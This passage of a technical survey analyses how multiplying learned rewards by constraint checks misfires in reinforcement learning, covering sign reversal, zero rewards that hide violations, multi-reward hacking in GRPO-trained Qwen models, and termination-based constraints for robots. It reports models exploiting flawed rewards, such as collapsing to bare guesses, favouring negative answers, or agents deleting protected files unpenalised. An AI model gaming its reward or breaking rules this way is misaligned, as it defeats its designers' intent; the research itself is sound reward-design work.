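| Compute the advantage from r, then multiply it by c | 0.84 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Add 3, multiply, then standardise | 1.59 | −0.86 | 0.12 | −0.86 |

Standardising twice even gives the two violations small positive advantages. This happens because the compliant letters now average slightly below zero, and training favours violations whenever that average is negative.

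The third method computes advantages from r alone and then applies the check, which sets the advantages of B and D to zero. Training therefore no longer pushes towards B, which had the highest advantage under r alone, but it doesn't push against B either. D should get a negative update for both its writing and the address, but it gets none. Its probability may still shift as training changes the others, but nothing in the update discourages the violation. C, which follows the rule, still gets the full negative update.

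A weight can avoid weakening negative updates if it depends on the sign of the advantage. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) does this for faults in particular passages of a response. If the response is below average, the faulty passages get a stronger negative update. If it is above average, the faulty passages keep their normal weight and the other passages get 1.2 times theirs. All these weights are positive, so they cannot make B's positive advantage negative. The method relies on the reward to do that, by deducting points for each fault.

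The order of operations also matters for sums, but less dangerously, because a larger penalty still counts against a response whether normalisation comes before or after the addition. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) analyses a length penalty added to a correctness reward. Normalising the total distorts the penalty's intended weight, which is preserved if the two parts are normalised separately.

### Pass rate times affinity

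The most explicit published analysis of a negative factor comes from Damani and colleagues. In their method, VARL, a function g turns the discriminator's estimate D into a reward, which multiplies the correctness check c. Their Proposition 1 splits the expected reward in two:

E[c × g(D)] = pass rate × affinity

The pass rate is the share of responses that pass the check, and the affinity is the average of g(D). Damani and colleagues write this average over all the model's responses, but the equation is exact if the average covers only the responses that pass. It is then the same identity as the one for r × c in the previous section.

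If the affinity is negative, passing the checks more often lowers the expected reward. With an affinity of −0.5, a model that passes half the time has an expected reward of −0.25, and one that passes 90% of the time has −0.45. A model that always fails gets 0, which is higher than both.

Proposition 2 shows how g determines the affinity. Let π be the probability that the model produces a response and ρ the probability of the same response among the examples. The best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ / (ρ + π). Inserting this into the average gives, up to sign and a constant, an f-divergence, a type of measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The choice of g therefore determines which measure of distance the model should reduce and where the reward is zero. Damani and colleagues compare four choices, and the table adds example rewards for a response that looks machine-made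 (D = 0.1) and one that looks like the examples (D = 0.9).

| g(D) | Reward at D = 0.1 | Reward at D = 0.9 | Affinity | Range of affinity | Limits on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D / (1 − D)), the logit | −2.20 | 2.20 | −KL(π, ρ) | 0 or below | none |
| log(1 + D / (1 − D)), the softplus | 0.11 | 2.30 | log 2 − KL(π, m) | 0 to 0.69 | lower limit only |
| √(D / (1 − D)) | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1 − H² | 0 to 1 | lower limit only |
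| D | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/2 − Δ/4 | 0 to 1/2 | both |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, H² the squared Hellinger distance and Δ the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Each is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The distribution m is the average of π and ρ.

The logit is a natural choice because it is the discriminator's raw output, before σ maps it into the range from 0 to 1, and so resembles the raw learned reward r. But its affinity is never positive, so the highest expected reward is 0. A model can reach that either by matching the examples perfectly or by failing every test. Even a model that matches perfectly has no incentive to pass, because its pass rate is multiplied by an affinity of zero.

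A preference-trained reward model's zero point might happen to fall low enough to do no damage. But here the reward is a discriminator's logit, and if the discriminator is well trained, the average logit of the model's own responses stays below zero until they are indistinguishable from the examples.

Damani and colleagues also want each individual reward to stay within fixed limits, because extreme rewards make the training updates noisy. Only g(D) = D satisfies both conditions. They used it in all their experiments, so those experiments did not test the logit.

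Their condition concerns an average, so it does not prevent every sign reversal. The two compliant landlord letters have an average reward of 0.5, so the affinity is positive and training does not favour violations overall, but D still beats C. Preventing that requires a non-negative reward for each response, which the last three functions in the table provide.

### Evidence from language-model training

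No published experiment appears to isolate sign reversal in the training of a language model, so the failure is known there only by derivation. The derivation is hardly open to doubt, since it needs only a negative r and a multiplication. But nobody has measured how often compliant responses have negative rewards in a real system, or how much compliance the model loses as a result.

A simple, direct test would be to train two copies of a model on r × c, adding a constant to r in one of them before multiplying. Without the check, the constant would make no difference to GRPO, so any difference in violations between the two would come from the multiplication. Such runs may be missing partly because teams who multiply rewards usually make them positive first. Li and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both compare each response with a reference response and apply σ, a technique that *Reward Shaping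 to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) studies in detail. OpenAI's helpfulness and safety scores both lie between 0 and 1.

There is indirect evidence that updates in the wrong direction are harmful. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often begins when an error in the reward model flips the sign of an advantage, so that training reinforces a bad response. For each response, they calculate how small a change in the weights w would flip the sign, and they reduce the influence of responses where a tiny change is enough. This method beat the others in most comparisons on a summarisation task and a set of general instructions, as judged by a separate reward model. The evidence is indirect because these flips come from errors in r, not from multiplying r by the constraint checks.

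Weng and colleagues multiplied the scores in stored groups of responses by the length factor of Li and colleagues and counted how often a response's advantage changed sign. This happened to 5.1% of advantages with a learned reward model, and to 18.6% and 11.5% with two kinds of language-model judge. When they first converted the same scores to 0 or 1, the rates fell to between 0.1% and 0.7%. Graded scores leave many responses close to the group mean, where a small change in the factor is enough to change the sign of the advantage.

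They also tested whether the flips did any damage. On the model Qwen3-4B, training with the length factor kept 75.5% of the quality gain that training without length control achieved, while making responses about 33% shorter. The team then trained three variants that intervened only where a sign had flipped:

| Treatment of flipped advantages | Quality gain kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
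| Leave them flipped | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| Set them to zero | 86.8% | 32.5% |
| Restore the sign, keep the new size | 83.6% | 30.9% |
| Restore the original advantage | 80.0% | 31.4% |

All three did better at a similar length, so even a small share of misdirected updates seems to reduce quality considerably. Sign reversal can't be the cause, because every reward in these experiments was already between 0 and 1. The count would also miss the reversal in the landlord letters, where C and D have negative advantages with or without the check and only their order is wrong. Only B's advantage changes sign, from 1.15 to −0.23, which is what the check is meant to do.

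## When the learned reward is zero

Keeping every learned reward at or above zero prevents sign reversal, but it doesn't guarantee that the check has any effect. Under the product rule, a violation lowers a response's score by exactly r. When r is 0, the response scores the same as if it had complied, even though the check detects the violation.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a hard problem. All eight fail and get r = 0, and three of them also delete files that the agent had to leave alone. Multiplying by the constraint check leaves every reward at 0, so the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0, and GRPO's formula would divide 0 by 0. *BV-Blend* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, while *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) sets the advantages to 0. Either way, all eight advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing about deleting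 files.

The update may not vanish completely, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference model. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that only this pull remains when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirms this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The pull does not help enforce the rule. If the reference model deletes files in three of eight attempts, the penalty tends to preserve that rate.

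Failed attempts can contain many violations. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing shell commands, and rewarded it only for completing the task. It succeeded about 12% of the time and averaged 3.71 harmful actions, such as deleting directories, per episode. Multiplying that reward by a check could have changed only the scores of successful episodes, since the others already scored 0. A separate penalty for each harmful action cut the average to 0.66 at a similar success rate.

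Most of these experiments use a correctness test instead of a learned reward. The multiplication works the same way, but correctness tests give exact zeros much more often than a reward model does.

### How often groups have no spread

For rewards of 0 or 1, Agrawal and colleagues give the probability that all G responses in a group score the same:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Here p is the chance that a single response scores 1. With p = 0.05 and G = 8, every response gets the same score in about 66% of groups, and that score is nearly always 0. When the team tested two Qwen2.5 models, every attempt scored 0 on 42% to 46% of the prompts in MATH, a standard set of problems, and on 79% to 83% of the prompts in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training through the data lowered these shares by only two to six percentage points.

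Multiplying by a check makes all-zero groups more common, because a response must be both correct and compliant to score above 0. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, about 17% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If half of its correct answers break a rule, about 43% of groups contain no response that scores above 0.

Most remedies for groups whose rewards are all equal aim to save computation or improve task performance. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including replacing such groups with new samples and predicting which prompts to skip. Discarding a group also discards its violations, so the model would learn the rule only from problems it can sometimes solve. When every attempt gets 0, Agrawal and colleagues instead use a second signal, another model's scores for the individual reasoning steps. The model can then learn about reasoning, but it would learn a separate rule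 only if designers used the check as the second signal.

### Rewards close to zero

A reward model rarely gives exactly 0, but the function σ, which prevents sign reversal, maps very negative scores to values near 0. A raw score of −4 becomes 0.018, so a violation lowers that response's reward by at most 0.018.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts get r = 0.01, the five compliant ones have an advantage of 0.77 and the three violations have −1.29, the same as if every r were 1. The check keeps its full effect until r is so small that the constant added to the standard deviation dominates.

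One successful attempt changes the picture. Suppose it gets r = 1 and the seven failures get 0.02:

| Attempts | r | c | r × c | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success that keeps the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.64 |
| Four failures that keep the rule | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.35 |
| Three failures that break the rule | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |

A violation now lowers a failed attempt's advantage by just 0.06, compared with 2.07 when all the rewards were equal. Sampling more attempts therefore solves only part of the problem. It makes a success more likely, which gives the group's rewards some spread, but failed attempts still get almost the same advantage whether or not they break the rule.

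### When one failed check hides the others

Designers often multiply several checks together, so failing one check makes the whole score zero, regardless of the learned reward and the other checks. A response that passes 15 of 16 checks scores the same as one that passes none. For hard constraints this is partly deliberate, since following fifteen rules does not excuse breaking the sixteenth. But a model that nearly always breaks at least one rule gets no credit for progress on the others. If it passes each of 16 independent checks 80% of the time, fewer than 3% of its responses pass them all.

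False alarms have the same effect. If each of the 16 checks wrongly fails 1% of compliant responses, about 15% of fully compliant responses score 0, and at an error rate of 5%, about 56% do.

Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Geometric Law*, analyse the problem for graded checks. Their model reads a description of a geometric figure and works out coordinates for it. A program then measures an error e for each constraint, such as the distance between a point and the line it should lie on. Solvers for such problems usually minimise the sum of squared errors, so the natural reward to try is

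exp(−(e₁² + … + e_C²) / 10) = exp(−e₁² / 10) × … × exp(−e_C² / 10)

where C is the number of constraints. The left side contains a sum, but the right side shows that the reward is a product of C graded checks, each between 0 and 1.

A single large error can bring this product close to 0. The team calls this outlier gradient masking. If one constraint is off by 7 units and the model reduces the error on another from 2 to 0, the reward rises only from 0.005 to 0.007. Without the outlier, the same improvement would raise it from 0.67 to 1. Cabral and colleagues prove that, for any reward based on the combined size of all the errors, the effect of improving one constraint shrinks towards zero as that combined size grows.

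They instead average separate terms, exp(−e / 0.1), one for each constraint. With 16 constraints, the same improvement adds about 1/16 with or without the outlier. The team also proves that, for random errors and a growing number of constraints, the product almost never exceeds a fixed threshold, while the sum of the terms almost always does. The sum exceeds it because it grows with the number of constraints, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the reward used in training, which divides the sum by that number.

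The masking is common in practice. Among 3,893 solutions that satisfied some constraints but not all, 60% scored below 0.1 with the product, compared with 3% with the average. The team then trained several versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a different reward, and tested them on 100 hard problems.

| Training reward | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 18% |
| Product of graded checks | 10% |
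| Average of graded checks | 9% |
| 1 if every constraint holds, otherwise 0 | 35% |
| Product, plus a bonus if every constraint holds | 18% |
| Average, plus a bonus if every constraint holds | 41% |

The last two rewards also subtract points for degenerate figures, such as those that put all the points in one place.

Replacing the product with an average did not help by itself. Both versions gave plenty of credit for figures that were still wrong. Once the reward included a bonus for full success, the average did far better than the product. But the all-or-nothing reward, which gives no credit for partial progress, also reached 35%. Each reward had only one training run, so the difference between 35% and 41% may be chance. The all-or-nothing reward probably worked because the untrained model already solved 37% of problems at the difficulty used for training, so many groups contained at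 least one success.

### Multi-Reward Hacking

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies how adding a second reward can ruin performance on the main task. The primary signal is correctness, and the auxiliary signal is an easier one, such as brevity. One of the rules the paper tests is AND, which takes the smaller of the two signals. Because both signals are 0 or 1, this is the same as multiplying them.

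Their theory describes a model that repeatedly chooses between three actions. One always earns nothing. The other two favour the auxiliary or the primary signal:

| Action | Earns both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the auxiliary signal | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Favours the primary signal | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The compatibility η is the chance of earning both signals. The primary success rate ρ is the chance that an attempt at the main task succeeds when it does not earn both signals. The auxiliary signal is easier to earn because the action that favours it always earns it.

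Theorem 1 covers every rule that treats the signals symmetrically, never falls when a signal rises, and gives more for one signal than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, and each GRPO update equals its expected value, the model ends up always choosing the action that favours the auxiliary signal, whatever it preferred at the start. The reason is a difference in average reward:

average for the auxiliary action − average for the primary action = (1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (reward for one signal − reward for none)

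With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the average of the two signals as the reward, the auxiliary action earns 0.55 and the primary action earns 0.505. This small gap is enough for the auxiliary action to take over, but slowly. In a simulation that started with the primary action at 45% and the auxiliary action at 5%, the primary action gained ground at first, and the auxiliary action reached 99% only after about 10,000 updates.

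Li, Woo and colleagues propose Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG, which makes one signal the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

correctness × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct response scores 1 if it also earns the auxiliary signal and 0.5 if it does not, while a wrong response always scores 0. With several auxiliary signals, each has its own λ, and the formula sums over the signals in both brackets. By Theorem 2, for η below 1 and any positive ρ and λ, training now converges on the primary action from any starting point. A response that earns only the auxiliary signal has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. If η and ρ are both 0, every reward is 0 and training changes nothing.

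Neither theorem covers the product, which is zero when only one signal is nonzero. In this model, the product gives a reward with probability η for either action, so it cannot distinguish them. The argument behind the theorems then implies that training reinforces whichever action the model being trained already chooses more often. If η is 0, the product rewards neither action.

#### The experiments

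The team trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems. In the "correct and brief" setting, the auxiliary signal rewards responses under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, and "both" is the share of single responses that are correct and short.

| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | Tokens | Both | 4B: pass@4 | Tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
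| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.6% | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 9 | 11.9% | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 15.4% | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| AND (same as the product) | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 9 | 12.7% | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| PG-OT | 0.151 | 9 | 13.7% | 0.203 | 9 | 19.4% |
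| Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 29 | 14.4% | 0.212 | 9 | 19.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 13.7% | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| TAG | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on brevity during training to try to make at least half of the responses short. PG-OT scores a response by its distance from the best trade-offs in its group. Dr. GRPO uses the equal sum without dividing by the standard deviation, and MO-GRPO standardises the signals separately before adding them.

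Every method except TAG and training on correctness alone led to very short responses, mostly bare guesses of about nine tokens. TAG lowered pass@4 by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with correctness alone and shortened responses by 33% and 44%.

The last column for each model suggests why the product collapsed too. On Qwen3-1.7B, training on correctness alone produced a model that was right 31% of the time, but only 4.3% of its responses were both right and short, as the product requires for any reward. A bare guess is always short and was right 12.5% of the time, so guessing received almost three times as much reward as reasoning. The product gave a correct 300-token solution the same 0 as a wrong one, so the model had little incentive to keep reasoning.

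The TAG model would have scored higher on the product than the model trained on the product, which learned to guess, because 16.4% of the TAG model's responses were both correct and short. It got there because TAG gave half credit to long correct solutions, which the model could then learn to shorten. The product gave those solutions no credit. At the start, only 0.6% of responses earned both signals, so if all problems were equally difficult, about 95% of groups of eight would have had no response with a positive product.

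In the "correct and negative" setting, the auxiliary signal rewards any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | Negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.7% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
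| Equal sum | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100.0% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 negative | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| AND (same as the product) | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian | 0.035 | 99.9% | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| PG-OT | 0.032 | 99.9% | 0.040 | 100.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.036 | 100.0% | 0.039 | 100.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.033 | 99.9% | 0.021 | 100.0% |
| TAG | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The product can reward a response only on the 5% of problems where the right answer is negative. On the other 95%, every response scores 0. The smaller model still learned a good deal from the 5%, but the larger one came to give negative answers 76% of the time. The zero scores probably allowed this, because a wrong minus sign on those problems did not lower the reward.

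The product does not always collapse. With two Llama models and a limit of 128 tokens, it kept accuracy between roughly 55% and 62%, compared with 77% for correctness alone and 63% to 66% for TAG. Both models started with at least 50% accuracy on their problems and could fit some reasoning within the limit. Collapse seems to depend on how rarely a model earns both signals at the start.

### Which signal should be the gate

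TAG is also a product, with correctness as the gate on brevity. The same formula could make compliance the gate on correctness instead. With λ = 1, the possible scores are:

| Outcome | Plain product | Correctness as gate | Compliance as gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, keeps the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, breaks the rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, keeps the rule | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, breaks the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

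The GDPO experiments on length used correctness as the gate, which raised accuracy but weakened compliance with the limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues also gate on correctness when they reward concise, well-organised reasoning, so that short or fluent wrong answers earn nothing. But this means the other signal has no effect on the reward when the answer is wrong. That is harmful if the other signal enforces a rule against deleting files, because the rule matters just as much when the agent fails its task.

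If the length limit were a hard constraint, TAG would have failed to enforce it on Qwen3-1.7B, where 45% of responses exceeded the limit. About three-quarters of those were wrong answers, which TAG doesn't push to be brief. But 42% of correct answers also exceeded the limit, compared with 46% of wrong ones, so giving half credit to correct answers that were too long also caused many of the violations. Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 never raised the share of short responses above 62%. The plain product kept virtually every response within the limit, but it ruined the model's performance in mathematics.

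With compliance as the gate, the eight failed coding attempts would no longer score the same. The five compliant ones would get 0.5 and the three that deleted files would get 0, giving advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. But compliance alone would then earn a reward, so an agent could get 0.5 on every problem by doing nothing. In the two-channel model, swapping the roles makes training converge on the action that always satisfies the check, even if it rarely accomplishes the main task.

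With a weighted sum, when every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards take only two values, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of the auxiliary weight. Li, Woo and colleagues use this to explain why even a small weight on the auxiliary signal is unsafe on hard problems, since a weight of 0.001 has the same effect in these groups as a much larger one. For a hard constraint, however, designers want the signal to have its full effect on failed attempts.

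Another option is to add the gate only in a second stage of training. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that their correctness gate gives little signal on hard problems, so they first teach the model to solve more of them by splitting each into sub-questions. A sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are right. This stage gave Qwen3-8B an average accuracy of 65.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO. The second stage, with the gate, then cut the average response from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens without reducing accuracy. If the gated signal were a hard constraint, though, nothing in the first stage would train the model to satisfy it.

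TAG's automatic method for choosing the anchor would probably not choose a hard constraint either. It trains a copy of the model briefly on each signal alone and selects the signal that changes the model least, assuming that large changes indicate a shortcut. For Qwen3-1.7B, the measured change was 0.29 per token for correctness and 3.47 for brevity. A ban on dangerous instructions also has an easy shortcut, refusing everything, so the method would tend to reject it however important the ban is.

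## Violations that cut off future reward

A robot gets a reward at every step, so its designers have to decide how a violation at one step should affect the rewards of later steps. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, scale down all of them. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, each violation carries a probability δ of ending the episode. The training run does not actually stop. The robot keeps moving in the simulator, but each reward counts only in proportion to the chance that the episode would have lasted that long. Up to a constant factor, the objective is:

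maximise E[Σ γᵗ × (1 − δ₀) × (1 − δ₁) × … × (1 − δ_t) × R_t]

R_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Each 1 − δ works like the check c, except that it multiplies every later reward as well as the current one. The method changes Proximal Policy Optimization in only two ways. It multiplies each reward by 1 − δ, and it replaces the flag that normally marks the end of an episode with δ.

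The formula for δ compares each violation with the worst recent ones:

δ = max over all constraints i of p_i × min(v_i / m_i, 1)

Here v_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it stays within the limit. The scale m_i is a running average of the largest violation of that limit in each batch of training data, so δ remains informative as violations get smaller. The maximum termination probability p_i determines how strictly training enforces the limit. Because δ takes the maximum over all constraints, breaking a second limit less badly at the same step does not increase δ.

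Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. Suppose m is 2 for this limit, p is 0.25 and a motor applies 3.5 newton-metres. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625. If the robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, its current and discounted future rewards add up to 100 points, and this one violation reduces that total by 6.25 points. If the factor multiplied only the current reward, the reduction would be 0.0625 points. If the robot repeated the violation at every step, the total would fall to about 13 points.

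On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 79.4% of attempts over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot, and they exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

### When ending the episode pays

Carrying the factor forward makes the robot lose more reward by violating a constraint when future rewards are positive, but gain more when they are negative. The table shows an undiscounted three-step episode in which the robot earns either +1 or −1 at every step.

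| Violations | Weights of the three rewards | Total at +1 per step | Total at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| δ = 0.5 at step 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| δ = 0.5 at steps 2 and 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.75 | −1.75 |
| δ = 1 at step 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |

The robot does best by keeping the rule when each step earns +1, but when each step earns −1, its total rises with every violation, so it does best by breaking the rule as badly as possible. A negative learned reward causes the same sign reversal in a single response, but the effect is larger here because a violation cancels a whole sequence of negative rewards.

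A violation at step t lowers the return by δ_t times the total reward the robot would otherwise have received from that step on. If that total is negative, the violation raises the return, whatever the sign of the current reward. With rewards of −1, −1 and +5, a violation with δ = 0.5 at the first step halves the return from 3 to 1.5, even though the reward at that step is negative. With rewards of +5, −1 and −1, the same violation at the second step raises the return from 3 to 4. A robot that has fallen or become stuck may well expect only negative rewards, and it would then gain by breaking its limits.

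Carrying the factor forward to later rewards also penalizes violations that occur when the current reward is 0, which would otherwise go unpenalized. This works as long as the robot's expected future reward is positive.

Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid the reversal by assuming that rewards are never negative. They write that this loses no generality if the reward has a lower bound, presumably because designers can add a constant to it. Adding the constant prevents the reversal, but it also changes the size of the penalty for a violation.

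Suppose a robot can walk slowly within its torque limit for 0.1 points per step, or walk fast for 1 point per step with a constant violation of δ = 0.0625. With γ = 0.99, walking slowly earns 10 points in total and walking fast earns 13, so the robot breaks the limit. Adding 0.5 to every reward changes the totals to 60 and about 20, so the robot stays within the limit. Without terminations, adding 0.5 would have raised both totals by 50 points and left the robot's choice unchanged.

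### Penalties that shrink during a violation

Many robot rewards contain penalties, for example for using too much power or for jerky movement. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* analyses what Constraints as Terminations does to them. The study trains a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions under lunar gravity. If R⁺ is the task reward, ψ the power the robot uses and λ the weight of the penalty, the scaled reward at one step is

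(1 − δ) × (R⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ) × R⁺ − λ × (1 − δ) × ψ

The factor shrinks the power penalty along with the task reward. With δ = 0.25, the penalty falls to three-quarters of its normal value, and with δ = 1 it falls to zero, however much power the robot uses. High power also tends to coincide with violations, because it comes from high joint torques and speeds, which the constraints limit. A robot that exceeds its torque limit is therefore penalized less for power when it is using a lot of power.

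The discount raises the robot's score only when the total reward is negative. Suppose a movement earns 1 point for the task and incurs a power penalty of 0.6, with no later rewards at stake. A violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.3, because the discount removes more task reward than power penalty. If the power penalty is 1.6, the same violation raises the score from −0.6 to −0.45.

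The lunar team's rule is that every term of the reward must be non-negative. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power, they add a reward for saving it:

weight × exp(−ψ / μ)

For the legs, the weight is 0.5 and μ is 450 watts. The robot earns 0.5 for using no power, 0.18 for using 450 watts and 0.07 for using 900 watts. The team rewrote the term for smooth movement the same way, and mapped a stability measure, which could be negative, onto the range from 0 to 1.

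A non-negative total would be enough to prevent the reversal, and making every term non-negative guarantees one even if the designers don't know how large a penalty can get. The drawback of the exponential is that it flattens out at high power. The robot loses 0.32 points for the first 450 watts but only 0.12 for going from 450 to 900, whereas an ordinary penalty subtracts the same amount for both.

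The rule also doesn't solve the problem at δ = 1, the team's extreme case. The factor then multiplies the whole reward by 0, so the reward still doesn't depend on how much power the robot uses during such a violation. However, the violation can no longer raise the return.

None of the study's experiments isolates the effect of this rule. The team compared its main policy with three others, each trained without some of the constraints, but all four used the non-negative rewards. For three of the limits, the table shows the share of time that the main policy and the policy trained without any soft constraints (those with p below 1) spent over the limit.

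| Limit | All constraints | No soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Distance of leg joints from their normal position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Speed of the body | 11.58% | 22.66% |

These results show that the constraints work, but they don't show that penalties would have weakened them. Testing the rule would require training a policy with the same constraints plus ordinary penalties for power and jerky movement.

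The speed limit also shows that non-negative rewards don't turn a soft constraint into a hard one. The robot had 10 seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away and a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, so it could reach the farthest targets without breaking the limit only by moving at that speed the whole time. With p at 0.25, reaching them was worth some violations.

### A survival bonus in SoloParkour

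*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) kept the total reward non-negative instead. The team trained the Solo-12 robot to climb, leap and crawl using images from a depth camera. The basic reward is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, and is negative when the robot moves backwards. The team added a survival bonus of 0.5 at every step and raised any negative total to 0.

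With the bonus, the sum falls below zero only if the robot moves backwards at more than 0.5 metres per second. Clipping removes the reversed incentive, but it also gives the robot the same reward for moving backwards quickly and very quickly. Within the clipped range, the robot still loses its later positive rewards if it commits a violation.

The final policies exceeded one measured joint's torque limit less than 4% of the time on most courses. The camera-based policy got further along the courses when trained without the constraints, but it broke the limits much more often. On the real robot, the constrained policies succeeded in 85% of trials. None of the experiments changed the bonus or the clipping, so they don't show how much either contributed.

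### Terminations that are too strict or too weak

In the original study of Constraints as Terminations, the robot could not learn when δ was set to 1 whenever it broke any limit, which is the obvious way to enforce a hard constraint. On flat ground in simulation, this strict termination earned a reward of 0, while the graded method averaged 683. Keeping the graded formula but setting p to 1 for every constraint also earned 0.

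Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its more than 60 constraint terms. Every reward is then 0 from the start, so the rewards don't distinguish better movements from worse ones. This is the same problem as the silenced violation, but it extends across whole episodes.

Their solution was to reserve p = 1 for the most dangerous events, such as hitting the ground with the knees or body, or stepping down too hard. For the other constraints, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could first learn to walk and then learn to satisfy them. Rules about walking style, such as keeping the body level, normally applied only on flat ground. When the team enforced them everywhere, the average success rate on the real obstacles fell from 79.4% to 34.4%, because the robot has to tilt its body to climb.

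The formula for δ can also make a constraint too weak. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-armed spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it and stop its rotation. The spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while gripping, but it approaches at about 0.1. If one constraint covers both phases, the approach produces violations of about 0.09 and sets the scale m. An excess drift of 0.01 during the grip then gives

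δ = 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.09 ≈ 0.03

The same scaling affects constraints with p = 1. If their violations are graded, δ reaches 1 only when a violation is as large as m, so a small violation of a supposedly hard limit removes only part of the future reward.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight limit that applies only during contact and has its own scale. With p raised to 0.5 for the tight limit, the same drift gives a δ of about 0.5. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, compared with 23.8% when a single constraint switched between the two limits. The switching constraint already allowed more speed during the approach, which should have reduced the dilution, so its lower success rate may have other causes as well.

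SoloParkour partly remedies the same problem by taking the square root of each violation before computing δ. In the spacecraft example, this would raise δ from about 0.03 to 0.08.

### The same problem with learned rewards

All four robot studies use hand-written rewards, so their designers can see where a reward might become negative. This is harder to see with learned rewards. Researchers ran into problems with the sign of learned rewards well before Constraints as Terminations, because episodes end even without constraint violations.

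Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (*Reward Learning with Trees*, 2022) learn rewards for flying a simulated aircraft from comparisons between pairs of flights. They estimate a total score for each flight, then build a decision tree that assigns a reward to each step. Like other preference data, the comparisons don't determine the zero point, so the team sets either the lowest or the highest score to 0, which makes all the rewards in the tree non-negative or non-positive, respectively.

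Whether rewards should be positive or negative depends on why episodes end. For landing, where episodes usually end in success, the team chose negative rewards so that the agent would not delay. For following and chasing another aircraft, episodes have a fixed length, so the sign does not affect the incentive, and the team chose positive rewards because they seemed easier to interpret.

Under Constraints as Terminations, the negative per-step reward used for landing would be dangerous, because breaking a rule would end the penalties just as landing does. Positive rewards would discourage violations, but they would also reward the aircraft for staying in the air. If landing and breaking a rule are both worth 0, neither a negative nor a positive per-step reward gives the right incentive for both.

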